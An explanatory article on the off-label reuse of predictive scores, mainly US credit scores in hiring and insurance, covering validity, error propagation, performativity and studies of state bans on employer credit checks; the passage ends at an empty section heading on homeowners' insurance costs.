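# Off-label reuse of predictive scores and general-purpose AI models

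## What a predictive score measures, and what changes when it is reused

A predictive score is a number that ranks cases by how likely a stated outcome is, such as a missed loan payment, a new arrest or a death in hospital. Analysts fit the score to predict that outcome from data about a person or a text. The best-known example is the credit score. American stores and finance companies began scoring applicants for credit in the late 1950s, and the large banks followed. Insurers, landlords and employers have since used the scores, or the records behind them, for other decisions. This gradual spread of a score into more decisions is called score creep. Foundation models, the large AI models behind chatbots and many other products, raise a similar problem because developers train them on broad data and test them on some tasks, and customers then use them for others.

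In *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (2017), the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas borrows the term "off-label" from medicine, where it describes giving a drug for a purpose that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. He applies it to any use of a product other than the one its makers intended. He counts a use of a credit rating as off-label whenever it does not directly help a lender judge how likely a prospective borrower is to pay.

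He adds that off-label use is always a matter of degree. Giving adults a stimulant that regulators approved for children with attention deficit disorder is a small stretch. Giving an anti-seizure drug for migraine is a bigger one, and giving farm animals antibiotics to make them grow is bigger still. A use can also stop being off-label. Doctors prescribed aspirin to lower the risk of heart attack before the agency approved that use in 1998. "Off-label" therefore means only that the evidence for the original use does not cover the new one, not that the new use is wrong.

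Rona-Tas defines off-label use by what the makers intended. A slightly different definition works better for other kinds of score, in which off-label use means use for a decision other than the one the makers built and checked the score for. The two definitions differ when an insurer takes credit records and refits the score by re-estimating its weights on insurance claims data. Rona-Tas still counts this as off-label, but under the second definition, an insurer that also tests the refitted score on claims is much closer to on-label use.

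### Building a credit score

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the usual procedure for building a credit score. The model builder draws a large sample of people's credit records at one date, then checks the same people's records 18 to 24 months later. By then a minority have defaulted, which usually means a payment is 90 days or more late on any debt. The sample must include many defaulters, and an old rule of thumb is to have at least 1,500.

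From the earlier records the builder derives candidate predictors, such as the share of a credit limit in use, the number of late payments and the age of the accounts. A typical model keeps eight to fifteen of them. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate the people who later defaulted from those who did not:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the predictors and the b's are the fitted weights. The builder converts the result into points on a scale, commonly 300 to 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers. The builder also tests the model on a "hold-out" part of the sample that was not used in the fitting. According to figures from the Fair Isaac Corporation, which makes the widely used FICO score, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, compared with less than 1% among those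 scoring 760 or more.

Predictive scores are often judged by their AUC and their calibration. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random case that had the outcome above a random case that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. For example, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk of defaulting on a loan should default. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated score would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the predicted rates would be about half the observed ones.

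Credit scoring companies do not have to publish either figure. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, estimated both independently, using the files of a million American households from 2004 to 2015. The widely used score they examined had an average AUC of about 0.85, with a marked drop during the 2007–2009 crisis. Their own machine-learning model, given the same kind of information, reached about 0.91. Measured against that model, the credit score put 41% of consumers in the wrong risk category. Among those in the "subprime" band, 22% defaulted at rates typical of the next band up and 15% at rates typical of the band below. So even when used for its original purpose, a score with a respectable AUC of 0.85 misplaces many people.

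### What the builder fixes

Anyone who builds a score this way settles five things, some unintentionally, that a new user inherits: the outcome it predicts, the population it is built on, the decision it informs and the consequences of errors, the incentives of the people scored, and the treatment those people received while the data were being collected.

The most obvious change when an employer reuses a credit score is the outcome of interest. The score predicts whether an applicant will be, say, 90 days late on a car loan, while the employer hopes that whatever makes people default also makes them worse at the job. Even if it does, the score predicts job performance much less well than it predicts default, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the score correlates 0.5 with default, proneness to default correlates 0.2 with job performance (ignoring signs), and there is no other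 link between score and performance. The score's correlation with performance is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in performance that the score explains, which is 1%. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a person with a better-than-average score has about a 53% chance of being a better-than-average worker, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

This arithmetic is weakest in assuming that there is no other link. Careful people may both pay their bills and work well, in which case the true figure could be higher. Testing this requires data on the new outcome, and employers have little evidence of their own. Insurers have more because they can match credit records to claims.

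A score can be less accurate on a new population even when the outcome it predicts stays the same. Model builders fit credit scores on people who have credit records, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has estimated that 11% of consumers have no score. Albanesi and Vamossy note that these people are disproportionately young, poor or from minorities. Among people who had scores, the score they examined was also less accurate for those groups, partly because short or thin files contain less information. A landlord whose applicants are mostly in their early twenties is therefore using the score where it is least accurate, and an AUC measured on all borrowers will overstate its performance for those applicants.

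Picking a cut-off means weighing the consequences of each kind of error. Suppose a lender earns $10 on each loan that is repaid and loses $90 on each default (again, invented figures). The lender breaks even at a default risk of 10%, because 0.9 × $10 equals 0.1 × $90, and should refuse anyone riskier. That reasoning doesn't carry over to hiring. An employer with fifty applicants for one post loses little by turning away a good one, while the applicant may lose a great deal. An employer who reused the lender's cut-off would be adopting a trade-off that no one had chosen for hiring.

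Off-label use also changes people's incentives. If a missed payment can keep someone from getting a flat or a job as well as a cheap loan, that person has more reason to pay on time. Rona-Tas grants that off-label use can be a powerful disciplining device for lenders, provided people understand the consequences. But it also gives people more reason to manage the record itself, for instance by paying bills that are reported to credit bureaus before bills that aren't. To the extent that they do this, the record becomes less useful for predicting anything else.

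### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

The fifth inheritance, past treatment, is the least intuitive, and the clearest examples come from medicine. One group of researchers built a model to predict the risk of death among patients in hospital with pneumonia. They meant to send low-risk patients home and admit the rest. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) explains that this prediction was a fair summary of the data, because asthma patients had done well after doctors had often given them intensive hospital care. If doctors had sent these patients home because of the low score, they would have removed the care that made the score low.

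This can happen without any statistical mistake. The model estimates how likely a patient is to die given the way doctors have been treating such patients, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to compare the risk of death if the patient goes home with the risk if the patient stays.

Adding treatment to the model as a predictor does not solve the problem. A New Zealand model of heart disease, built on the records of over 400,000 people, predicts an 11% risk over five years for a hypothetical woman who smokes and takes blood pressure pills. For an otherwise identical woman who doesn't take the pills, it predicts 8%. People on the pills probably had a history of high blood pressure that raised their risk and that the model left out, so the lower figure is not a reason for the first woman to stop taking them.

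Van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide treatment has to estimate the risk under each treatment option, which they call prediction under interventions. Randomised trials provide these estimates directly, though they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. With ordinary records, the analyst must make and defend assumptions about why some people got the treatment and others did not. The authors also describe a prediction paradox, in which doctors change treatment in response to a score, and predictions that assumed the old treatment may then no longer be accurate.

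In lending, too, a person's measured default risk is their risk under the interest rate and repayment schedule that lenders offered. In a study that Rona-Tas cites, researchers assigned loan terms at random and found that higher rates and faster repayment made default more likely. A low score under one set of terms is therefore not evidence about whether the same borrower would default under another.

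### Validity belongs to a use

The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly with two other bodies and last revised in 2014, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. The handbook rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". A mathematics exam may be good at placing pupils in next year's course, but that is not evidence that a school should use it to hold pupils back or to judge their teachers. Under the handbook, developers must supply evidence for the uses they propose, and a user who wants the scores for something else is responsible for supplying evidence for that use.

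Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns the rule into a procedure. Whoever proposes a use should write out the chain of inferences from the raw responses to the decision, then check each link. For credit reports in hiring, the chain might run from late payments to carelessness with money, then to general carelessness, and finally to poor work. More ambitious claims need more support. Kane insists that validating what a score means does not validate a use that rests on it. A use can also fail even though the score means what its makers thought, so a credit score that proved worthless for hiring could still predict default well. He also counts consequences as part of the assessment, so harm alone can make a use unacceptable.

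Not everyone in the field accepts this vocabulary. *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) describes an opposing view that validity belongs to the instrument rather than to the inferences people draw from it. The disagreement is largely about terminology. Someone who considers a bathroom scale valid in itself would still want separate evidence before using it to choose airline pilots. On either view, a score should be revalidated, meaning tested on the new outcome, population and decision, before anyone relies on it for the new use.

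### Error propagation

So far the trouble has been inside each new use. Rona-Tas is more interested in what happens when many uses draw on the same records, and he describes two mechanisms. The one he calls error propagation is easy to write down. In plain notation, a rating R is

R = w(X + m) + e

where X stands for the person's true characteristics, m for mistakes in the file, w for the weights, and e for the error the prediction would make even with a perfect file. A second user who refits the score gets new weights and a new prediction error:

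R′ = w′(X + m) + e′ = w′X + w′m + e′

Refitting a score corrects its weights but not the errors in the records it uses. If a person's record wrongly includes someone else's unpaid debt, they will usually look worse than they should to everyone who uses that record.

Large lenders can tolerate these pricing errors because overcharged and undercharged customers roughly cancel out across a portfolio, but each overcharged customer still pays too much. Shared records also concentrate errors on fewer people. Suppose four decisions, on a loan, a flat, an insurance policy and a job, each go wrong for 5% of people. If the errors are independent, the chance that one person suffers all four is 0.05⁴, or about 1 in 160,000. If the errors all come from the same faulty file, the chance is 1 in 20. The average number of errors per person is 0.2 in both cases. Fewer people suffer any error when the file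 is shared, 5% instead of about 18.5%, but those who do suffer one are affected in all four decisions. A study that measures only average accuracy, one market at a time, will not detect this.

The best measurement of how common such errors are in real files is old. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on 1,001 people who had reviewed 2,968 of their own credit reports with an expert's help. One in four found an error that might affect their score, and one in five got a correction after disputing it. According to the FTC's summary, the correction changed the score of 13% of participants, and 5% had errors that could affect whether they got credit or on what terms. Most changes were modest. About one person in 20 had a score change by more than 25 points, and one in 250 by more than 100.

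The research group PERC (2017) concludes that errors of some kind are fairly common but errors with large effects are rare. In its own study, only 0.5% had an error large enough to drop them a risk tier, compared with 2.2% in the FTC data. The 2.2% is lower than the 5% because it counts single reports, and most people have three. PERC's conclusion seems right, but with over 200 million Americans on file, even half a percent is about a million people. The FTC's count also leaves out errors in people's favour, which nobody disputes, and disputes that failed. When the FTC went back to 121 people with unresolved disputes, 84 still believed some information was wrong and 37 had come to accept it.

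Newer figures are less useful than the FTC's 5%, because the surveys behind them did not verify errors or recalculate anyone's score. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024) surveyed 4,308 volunteers, and 44% of those who managed to check their reports found at least one mistake. Many of the mistakes were misspelled names or old addresses, but 27% found a mistake about a debt. The volunteers were not representative, and people who suspect an error are presumably more likely to look. In a representative survey that Consumer Reports ran in October 2023, only 11% of Americans who had ever checked a report had spotted an error. The FTC's figure also suggests a limit to the four-decision illustration, since the error may be in only one bureau's file, and a landlord who buys from another bureau will not see it.

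### Enhanced performativity

Rona-Tas's other mechanism, enhanced performativity, can operate even when the credit file is accurate. Ratings affect the behaviour they predict, which economists and sociologists call performativity. A borrower with a low score pays more for credit, and the extra cost makes them more likely to miss payments, as the score predicted. Off-label use strengthens this effect because the low score now also raises the borrower's insurance premium or loses them a job.

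His equations reduce to the following, if one keeps a single earlier rating and leaves out measurement error. A person's characteristics today depend partly on the last rating, through the price of credit, and partly on other circumstances:

X(now) = a·R(before) + circumstances

With off-label use, the circumstances depend on the last rating as well:

circumstances = b·R(before) + chance

Since today's rating is w times today's characteristics, plus error, substituting gives

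R(now) = w(a + b)·R(before) + chance and error

Without off-label use, b disappears and the carry-over is w·a. Suppose, for illustration, that w·a is 0.3. An undeserved drop of 10 points then leaves a drop of 3 points at the next rating and about 1 at the one after. If off-label uses double the carry-over to 0.6, the same initial drop leaves a drop of 6 points at the next rating, then 3.6, then about 2.

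Rona-Tas thinks people can escape the loop, because relatives help out and a landlord can ignore a poor score. He worries more about what he calls turbo performativity, where the results of off-label decisions go directly into the data behind the rating. In 2007 the credit bureau Equifax bought a payroll company that held employment records on a large part of the American workforce, and it later sold lenders a product that combined income and wealth data with credit history. If someone loses a job because of a wrong score, such a product counts the error twice, once in the credit history and again in the lower income.

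Rona-Tas called the data on performativity weak when he wrote, because it is hard to separate the effect of behaviour on scores from the effect of scores on behaviour. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) separate the two by using a scoring rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. Two people with practically the same report can therefore get different scores because one of them applied for a second loan a day later than the other. An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This had no effect on default among people with clean records, but among those with earlier black marks, default over the next two years rose by 3.2 percentage points. Duarte and Fonseca attribute at least 13% of the relationship between score and default in this second group to the score itself.

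A second study, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*, found a much larger effect in the same direction. On an online lending marketplace, a FICO score one standard deviation higher cut defaults over the following year by 76%. This evidence comes from a rule change in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, so it may not generalise to more ordinary times. Neither study isolates the part of the effect that Rona-Tas cares about most, because a lower score may hurt people through more expensive loans, more expensive insurance or a refused tenancy, and the estimates do not separate these.

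Performativity also complicates the measures of quality. Rona-Tas pointed out that a self-fulfilling rating becomes more accurate, at least in the short run, by trapping people. Duarte and Fonseca refine this point. A scoring company would want to limit the defaults its scores cause if it aimed for accurate forecasts, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from non-defaulters, which is what AUC measures, because each default the score causes would then count in its favour.

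## Credit reports in hiring

American employers who check an applicant's credit usually see the credit report, not the score, as Ballance, Clifford and Shoag mention in a footnote to *No More Credit Score*. Hiring is therefore an off-label use of the records behind the score. In one respect this is looser than reusing the score, because the score's weights were fitted to an outcome and tested. An employer reading a report has to make up the weights and decide, for instance, how much an unpaid hospital bill should count against a forklift driver.

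Surveys of how often employers check applicants' credit are old. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) reports that about 60% of employers surveyed in 2010 by the Society for Human Resource Management, a professional association, checked the credit of some or all applicants. In the association's 2012 survey, the figure was 47%. Both figures are shares of employers, many of which check credit only for some jobs. Demos, a policy group that campaigns against the practice, surveyed low- and middle-income households with credit card debt. About one in seven respondents recalled an employer asking to check their credit, and roughly as many weren't sure. One in ten unemployed respondents said an employer had turned them down because of their credit report.

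Credit bureaus and screening firms market credit reports as information about character, financial prudence and the risk of fraud. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat interviewed 57 hiring managers for a study published in 2019, and they gave similar reasons for using the reports. According to Friedberg and colleagues, the managers wanted to prevent theft and embezzlement, avoid negligent-hiring lawsuits, and judge applicants' honesty and moral character. They made decisions in a complex and informal way, and most firms let applicants explain a bad entry.

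Employers may weigh the same credit report differently for different applicants. O'Brien and Kiviat (2018) tested this in *Disparate Impact?*, an experiment with 1,050 hiring professionals. Adding a bad credit report to an applicant's file made them less likely to hire women relative to men, and lowered the starting salary they recommended for Black applicants relative to white ones.

In *Seeking Solutions to Financial History Discrimination*, the legal scholar Lea Shepard argues that the way employers now read credit reports promotes discrimination and that a statistical score could reduce it. A score would at least treat identical files identically. But someone would have to refit it to an outcome at work, and that would work only if credit histories predict such an outcome.

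### Credit history as a predictor of work

A bad credit record can come from a lasting trait, such as carelessness, or from a layoff or an illness in the family. Employers who check credit to judge character are interested in the lasting trait. In *Is Credit Status a Good Signal of Productivity?*, Weaver (2015) tried to isolate it using data up to 2010 from a national survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, when they were in their teens or early twenties. He measured productivity by wage growth and found that the part of credit status that reflected stable character did not significantly predict it.

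Weaver used proxies for credit status rather than credit reports, and a noisy proxy tends to make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Wage growth is also a rough measure of job performance. In a University of Illinois news release, he acknowledged that employers may have other reasons for checking credit. He also extended the warning to employers who screen applicants on any correlation found in a large dataset.

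*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence, using actual bankruptcy records linked to tax data. It studied "hidden" bankruptcy flags, which no longer show on a person's credit report. Among people with similar basic characteristics, a hidden flag was strongly associated with trouble in the credit market but did not predict measures of job performance. Lenders and employers could not see these flags, so the flags could not have caused the trouble by making loans more expensive or jobs harder to get. This is close to a direct test of off-label use, because it checks whether a fact that is informative for lending is also informative for hiring. However, it covers only bankruptcies, most of them old.

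Friedberg and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer, which found little correlation between employees' credit histories and their appraisal ratings or dismissals.

These measures would reveal little about theft. Serious theft is rare, so credit reports could help predict it without any visible difference in average wages or appraisals. If 1 in 200 workers with clean reports stole from an employer, and 1 in 100 of those with bad reports did, an employer who rejected everyone with a bad report would turn away 99 honest people for every thief. That makes little sense for warehouse work, but it might for a job that gives one person control of clients' savings. The case for credit checks is therefore strongest in a few positions of trust, and even there it depends on a link between bad credit and theft that the studies above did not measure.

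Some economists infer from employers' behaviour that the reports must be useful. Corbae and Glover's *Employer Credit Checks* (2024) models workers who differ in how likely they are to default and how much profit they bring an employer. In the calibrated model, highly productive workers seldom default, so firms create more jobs for people with good credit. An unemployed worker then needs good credit to get a job, but if her credit is bad, she needs a job to repair it. This is one form of what Rona-Tas calls enhanced performativity.

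Banning credit checks in the model ends this trap but makes it harder for firms to tell workers apart. Corbae and Glover find that the ban lengthens the average time unemployed by 2 days for highly productive workers and shortens it by 13 days for less productive ones. The result depends on a link between productivity and repayment that comes from the calibrated model, not from measurements of workers' productivity.

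### Who gained from the bans

Washington State passed the first restriction on employer credit checks in 2007, and other states followed over the next several years. Because the states acted at different times, economists could compare changes in states with restrictions with changes elsewhere over the same period.

Friedberg and colleagues studied the people the bans were supposed to help. They used a federal survey that began with 42,030 households in 2008 and recorded each person's weekly employment status until 2013. The survey also asked whether the household had failed to meet its essential expenses at some point in the past year. The researchers counted people who said yes as financially distressed, which gave them 2,888 spells of unemployment for this group, compared with 7,361 for everyone else. They had no credit reports, but in a separate survey, 57% of people who found it very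 difficult to pay their bills reported a subprime credit score, compared with 19% of others.

Their model estimates the weekly rate h at which unemployed people find work:

log h = baseline + β × ban + personal characteristics + state + month

For distressed job-seekers β was 0.28, which the paper reports as a 28% increase in the job-finding rate. (The exact conversion, e^0.28, gives 32%.) The increase reported in the 2017 draft was 25%. The paper estimates that the average distressed job-seeker found work about seven weeks sooner and earned an extra $3,700. Before the bans, 21.5% of distressed job-seekers in these states found work within three months, compared with 27.2% of the others. Afterwards the gap more or less closed.

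Two checks make this more convincing. The gain appeared among people whose last job was of a kind the bans covered, but not among those from exempt jobs. The real result was also stronger than 96.7% of the results obtained when imaginary bans were assigned to states at random 1,000 times.

The effect on people without money trouble is less certain. The estimate was close to zero, but its margin of error includes a fall of about 12% in their job-finding rate. Because this group is much larger, a fall of roughly 10% would cancel the gains of people in financial distress. Friedberg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Their data also cover only a few years of high unemployment.

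Ballance and colleagues, in a study published in *Labour Economics* in 2020, compared neighbourhoods instead of individuals. They used credit bureau data to find census tracts (small statistical areas) with an average score below 620, and matched these to government counts of employed residents. After a ban, employment in the low-score tracts rose relative to similar tracts in other states. The estimated gain varied considerably between versions of the study. The first draft, Clifford and Shoag's *No More Credit Score* (2016), gives 1.9–3.3%. A later draft by Ballance and colleagues gives 3.7–7.5%, and Friedberg and colleagues quote 3.5–7.5% for the 2020 version.

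A local boom in poor neighbourhoods could explain such a result, so the paper also examines commuters. Connecticut, for example, banned employer credit checks while neighbouring Massachusetts did not. If the ban mattered, people from Massachusetts tracts with low credit scores should have become more likely to work in Connecticut, even with total employment in their tract held constant. The paper found this pattern across all such border areas. The gains were largest in government jobs, and there were none in finance, which most of the bans exempt.

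The direction of this finding is easier to believe than its size. Credit checks fell by only 7–11% in the ban states, which seems too little to raise employment in a whole neighbourhood by several percent. Ballance and colleagues reply that their count of checks comes from one bureau and is very noisy, and that employers do not spread checks evenly across jobs and places. In 6–8% of trials with imaginary bans, the estimated effect was also as large as that of the real one. Traub and McElwee, in *Bad Credit Shouldn't Block Employment*, a Demos report that supports the bans, say that exemptions, weak enforcement and poor publicity made the laws less effective. If they are right, these studies measure the effects of a partial ban, and a stricter one could have larger effects in either direction.

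### What employers did instead

The employment gains in low-score tracts came at the expense of tracts with average scores between 630 and 650, just above the lowest group, and total employment did not change. To find out why, Ballance and colleagues examined 74 million online job advertisements. In low-score cities covered by a ban, the share of advertisements asking for a college degree rose by about 5 percentage points, or 22%, and the experience employers asked for rose by about three months, or 26%. Economists call this signal substitution, meaning that employers who lose one way of sorting applicants rely more on others.

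Replacing a credit check with a degree requirement can exclude more Black applicants than before, because in tracts with more Black residents, college graduates are scarcer relative to people with credit scores above 620. Using census survey data, Ballance and colleagues found that Black employment fell by about 1 percentage point relative to other groups after a ban on employer credit checks. They found a drop about half as large for people under 22, but it was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for existing trends among young people in each state.

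Bans on credit checks may also have led employers to advertise fewer jobs. In *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (2022), Cortés, Glover and Tasci compared online vacancies in occupations covered by a ban with those in exempt occupations in the same county, and with those in the same occupations nationally. Vacancies in the covered occupations fell by 5.5%. The fall was larger in counties with many subprime residents, and smaller in occupations where employers had other information about applicants. It was largest in routine jobs, which Cortés and colleagues take as a sign that credit reports contain information relevant to such work, but employers would have behaved the same way if they merely believed this.

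The 5.5% is a fall in covered vacancies relative to exempt ones. Covered vacancies could have fallen by 5.5% while exempt ones did not change, or fallen by 3% while exempt ones rose by about 2.5%. Friedberg and colleagues suspect something like the second, because in their data people without money trouble moved towards exempt jobs after the bans. An early version of the vacancy study, *The unintended consequences of employer credit check bans on labor and credit markets*, also reported faster-rising unemployment and more missed debt payments. The 2019 draft separated out the labour market analysis and described its unemployment estimates as less precise than those for vacancies.

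### Why removing a weak signal can hurt

*Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) found that bans on employer credit checks reduced job-finding among Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points and raised involuntary job losses among Black new hires by 4 points. Campaigners had expected the opposite, since Black applicants have worse credit on average.

Earlier versions expressed the first result in other units, so it seems to have changed more than it did. One draft, whose abstract Public Citizen reproduced, gave a drop of 7 to 16 log points (roughly 7–15%). The 2019 draft gave 14%. A fall from 20% to 17%, for example, is a drop of 3 percentage points and also of 15%, so the published figure may be consistent with both drafts. The estimate for involuntary job losses rose from 3 to 4 points.

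Bartik and Nelson argue that the effect of removing a signal depends on how precise it is compared with the remaining signals, and not necessarily on which group has the better average. They estimate that the noise in employers' other screening tools, such as interviews, has a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white applicants.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Black and white applicants are equally good on average and that their quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Employers hire anyone they estimate to be at least 0.5 above the average. An interview measures quality with an error whose standard deviation is 1 for white applicants and 1.6 for Black applicants. A credit report is less accurate, with an error whose standard deviation is 2 for both groups.

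A sensible employer trusts a noisy signal less and keeps the estimate closer to the average. Fewer applicants from the group with noisier signals therefore clear the bar, even though just as many of them are good enough. The arithmetic gives these hiring rates:

| | Interview and credit report | Interview only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 25.1% | 24.0% | −1.1 points |
| Black applicants | 21.2% | 17.3% | −3.9 points |

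The credit report is an equally poor predictor for both groups, but it adds more information about Black applicants because employers learn less from interviewing them. Without the report, good Black applicants lose a chance to offset an unhelpful interview. Employers also misjudge more of the people they hire, which fits the rise in involuntary job losses.

The example assumes that employers compare each report with the average for the applicant's own group. They might instead apply the same standard to everyone, and Black applicants' reports might be worse for reasons unrelated to their work. In that case, with these numbers, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between the two groups' reports would cancel the benefit of the credit check. With a larger gap, a ban would help Black applicants. So the theory does not settle whether bans help or hurt, and O'Brien and Kiviat's experiment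 gives reason to doubt that employers read reports as even-handedly as the example assumes. Bartik and Nelson's argument depends on their estimates of what happened to Black workers after the bans.

### Where the studies disagree

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies measured different groups. Friedberg and colleagues followed people of all races who had recent money trouble, while Bartik and Nelson's result concerns Black job-seekers, with or without money trouble. In Friedberg and colleagues' sample, 17% of the people with recent money trouble were Black, compared with 12% of the rest. A ban could easily help people with recent money trouble as a group while harming Black job-seekers as a group.

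The gains for distressed job-seekers are also consistent with the finding, common to all four studies, that overall employment barely changed. Friedberg and colleagues calculate that a 28% higher job-finding rate would raise employment among the distressed by about 2 percentage points. Distressed people make up 18% of the labour force, so total employment would rise by less than 0.4 points, too little for these studies to detect.

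The evidence against Bartik and Nelson's finding that the bans hurt Black workers is weak. Friedberg and colleagues first found a slight improvement for Black job-seekers, but when they restricted their sample to resemble Bartik and Nelson's, they found a similarly sized decline. Their survey included so few Black job-seekers in ban states that neither estimate is reliable. Ballance and colleagues, using different data, also found relative losses for Black workers. Because two studies found losses, harm is more likely than not, but neither shows how the bans affected Black applicants with bad credit, whom they may still have helped.

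The main disagreement is about whether credit reports help employers choose good workers. If they do, the financially distressed workers hired after a ban should have been worse matches and left sooner. Friedberg and colleagues found that these workers left at a rate about a quarter lower than distressed workers hired without a ban. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that employers had been using the reports to avoid bad hires. But it would not be explained by the reports being useless either, because banning useless reports should not have changed how long people stayed. The researchers call the result surprising and note that their measures would miss rare and costly events such as embezzlement.

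### Deleting a mark from the file

Bans hide credit reports from employers. Other studies examine what happens when a bad entry disappears from the file, so that lenders and landlords can't see it either.

Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman studied people in Sweden who had defaulted on pawnshop loans. A rule change removed the record of default from some of these people's files, and Friedberg and colleagues report that those people then had substantially higher employment. The improvement was about as large as what Friedberg and colleagues' own estimate implies for American bans on employer credit checks.

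Dobbie and colleagues found a different result for American bankruptcy flags, which stay on a credit report for seven years after one type of bankruptcy and ten years after another. They compared people whose flags came off at different times. When a flag came off, credit limits and borrowing rose considerably, but employment and earnings hardly changed. They also looked at bankruptcy filers in the first four states to ban employer credit checks and again found no gain in yearly employment. Friedberg and colleagues repeated that analysis and got the same result. They suggest that finding a job a few weeks sooner may not show up in annual figures, and that people who filed for bankruptcy years ago differ from people in financial trouble now.

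The two countries' results need not conflict. A bankruptcy flag may matter little to employers by the time it is removed. In a 2012 survey, 31–61% of employers, depending on the type of job, named debts in collection as the most important item on a report, and only 3–17% named bankruptcy. Removing the flag also leaves most of a bad report in place. It raised scores by only about 10 points, from an average just under 600, and more than half of the people who had filed still had late payments on record. Cortés and colleagues add that after seven to ten years, employers probably learn far more from a person's work history than from the old bankruptcy. The Swedish change removed marks that were only three years old, from the records of people with a different kind of debt.

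### The law in 2026

No federal law bans employer credit checks. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, has argued that they can be illegal when they disproportionately exclude minority applicants and the employer cannot justify them. It has had little success in court. In 2014 it lost a case against Kaplan, an education company, and the judges noted that the commission ran credit checks for most of its own positions.

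Restrictions have therefore come from states and cities. Fuchs's *New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict Employers' Use of Credit History* lists the other ten states as California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Nevada, Oregon, Vermont and Washington, and also lists cities including Chicago and Philadelphia. Some earlier studies counted eleven states before New York acted because they included Delaware, which passed a law in 2014. All these laws exempt some jobs, most often in finance, management and police work. In the ten states that Friedberg and colleagues studied, the share of unemployed people whose last job had been exempt ranged from 13% in Nevada to 41% in Maryland.

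New York's statewide ban took effect on 18 April 2026 and closely follows a New York City law of 2015. Employers may not request or use an applicant's or employee's credit history, whether it comes from a report, a score or questions to the person about debts and bankruptcies. The law exempts:

- employers that a law or a self-regulatory body requires to use credit history
- police officers, peace officers and other law enforcement staff
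- appointed posts of high public trust that involve a state background investigation
- jobs that legally require a bond
- jobs that legally require a security clearance
- non-clerical jobs with regular access to trade secrets, intelligence or national security information
- jobs with signing power over $10,000 or more of other people's money, or with a fiduciary duty or authority to make transactions of that size for the employer
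- jobs whose regular duties let the employee change digital security systems

Several of these exemptions cover the positions of trust where the argument about theft is strongest. They do not require an employer to show that credit history predicts anything about the job.

Fuchs expects courts and state agencies to read the exemptions narrowly. As written, the law also protects New York residents who apply for jobs in other states. It goes further than the other bans by forbidding credit bureaus and background-check companies to supply credit information for jobs that are not exempt. Those companies may challenge that part in court by arguing that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act overrides it.

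## Credit scores in home and car insurance

Employers who read credit reports have to guess how much each entry matters. American insurers take more care, refitting the same credit records to insurance claims to produce a separate credit-based insurance score. They use this score to predict how much a customer will cost them in claims. They do not need it to predict whether the customer will pay the premium, because they can cancel the policy of anyone who stops paying.

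The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study ordered by Congress, describes the history of these scores. Fair Isaac sold the first modern version for home insurance in 1993 and added one for car insurance in 1995. The data company ChoicePoint released a rival around the same time. Competition helped the scores spread. In the early 1990s, Progressive used better risk prediction to find drivers whom other insurers were overcharging and won some of them over with lower prices, which gave its rivals a strong reason to improve their own predictions. By 2007, the fifteen largest car insurers, which held 72% of the market, all used credit-based scores.

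Developers build an insurance score much as they build a credit score, except that they fit the weights to losses on past policies. They often measure those losses by the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums received. Suppose drivers in two groups each pay $1,000 a year, and the insurer pays out $600 per driver in one group and $800 in the other. If the second group also has more late payments, credit records contain information about risk that is missing from the existing prices. This conclusion holds only if those prices already reflect age, driving history and other risks accurately.

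### The evidence that the scores predict claims

The FTC tested the scores on car insurance policies from five companies, which together had 27% of the market in 2000. It sorted customers into tenths by insurance score. On cover for damage to other people's property, the companies paid out nearly twice as much for the lowest-scoring tenth as for the highest. After the FTC adjusted for driving history, age and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. Low-scoring customers filed more claims, but the average claim was about the same size, except on the cover that includes theft.

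The insurers supplied these data, which actuaries had first gathered for a study funded by industry trade associations. The FTC therefore compared the data with a separate claims database and found a similar pattern over the same year. In the following six months the relationship was much flatter for collision cover, which may mean that a score becomes less useful as it ages. The scores are also weak predictors of whether any one driver will make a claim. Customers in the lowest tenth of scores made only about 12 collision claims a year per 100 insured cars, so most made none.

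There is less public evidence on home insurance. In a study published in 2000, a MetLife actuary found that home insurance customers with the worst values on individual credit measures often had loss ratios over 90% higher than those with the best. The difference for car insurance was roughly 50%. The Texas Department of Insurance later found that home insurers in the state paid out less for customers with higher scores.

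### What homeowners pay

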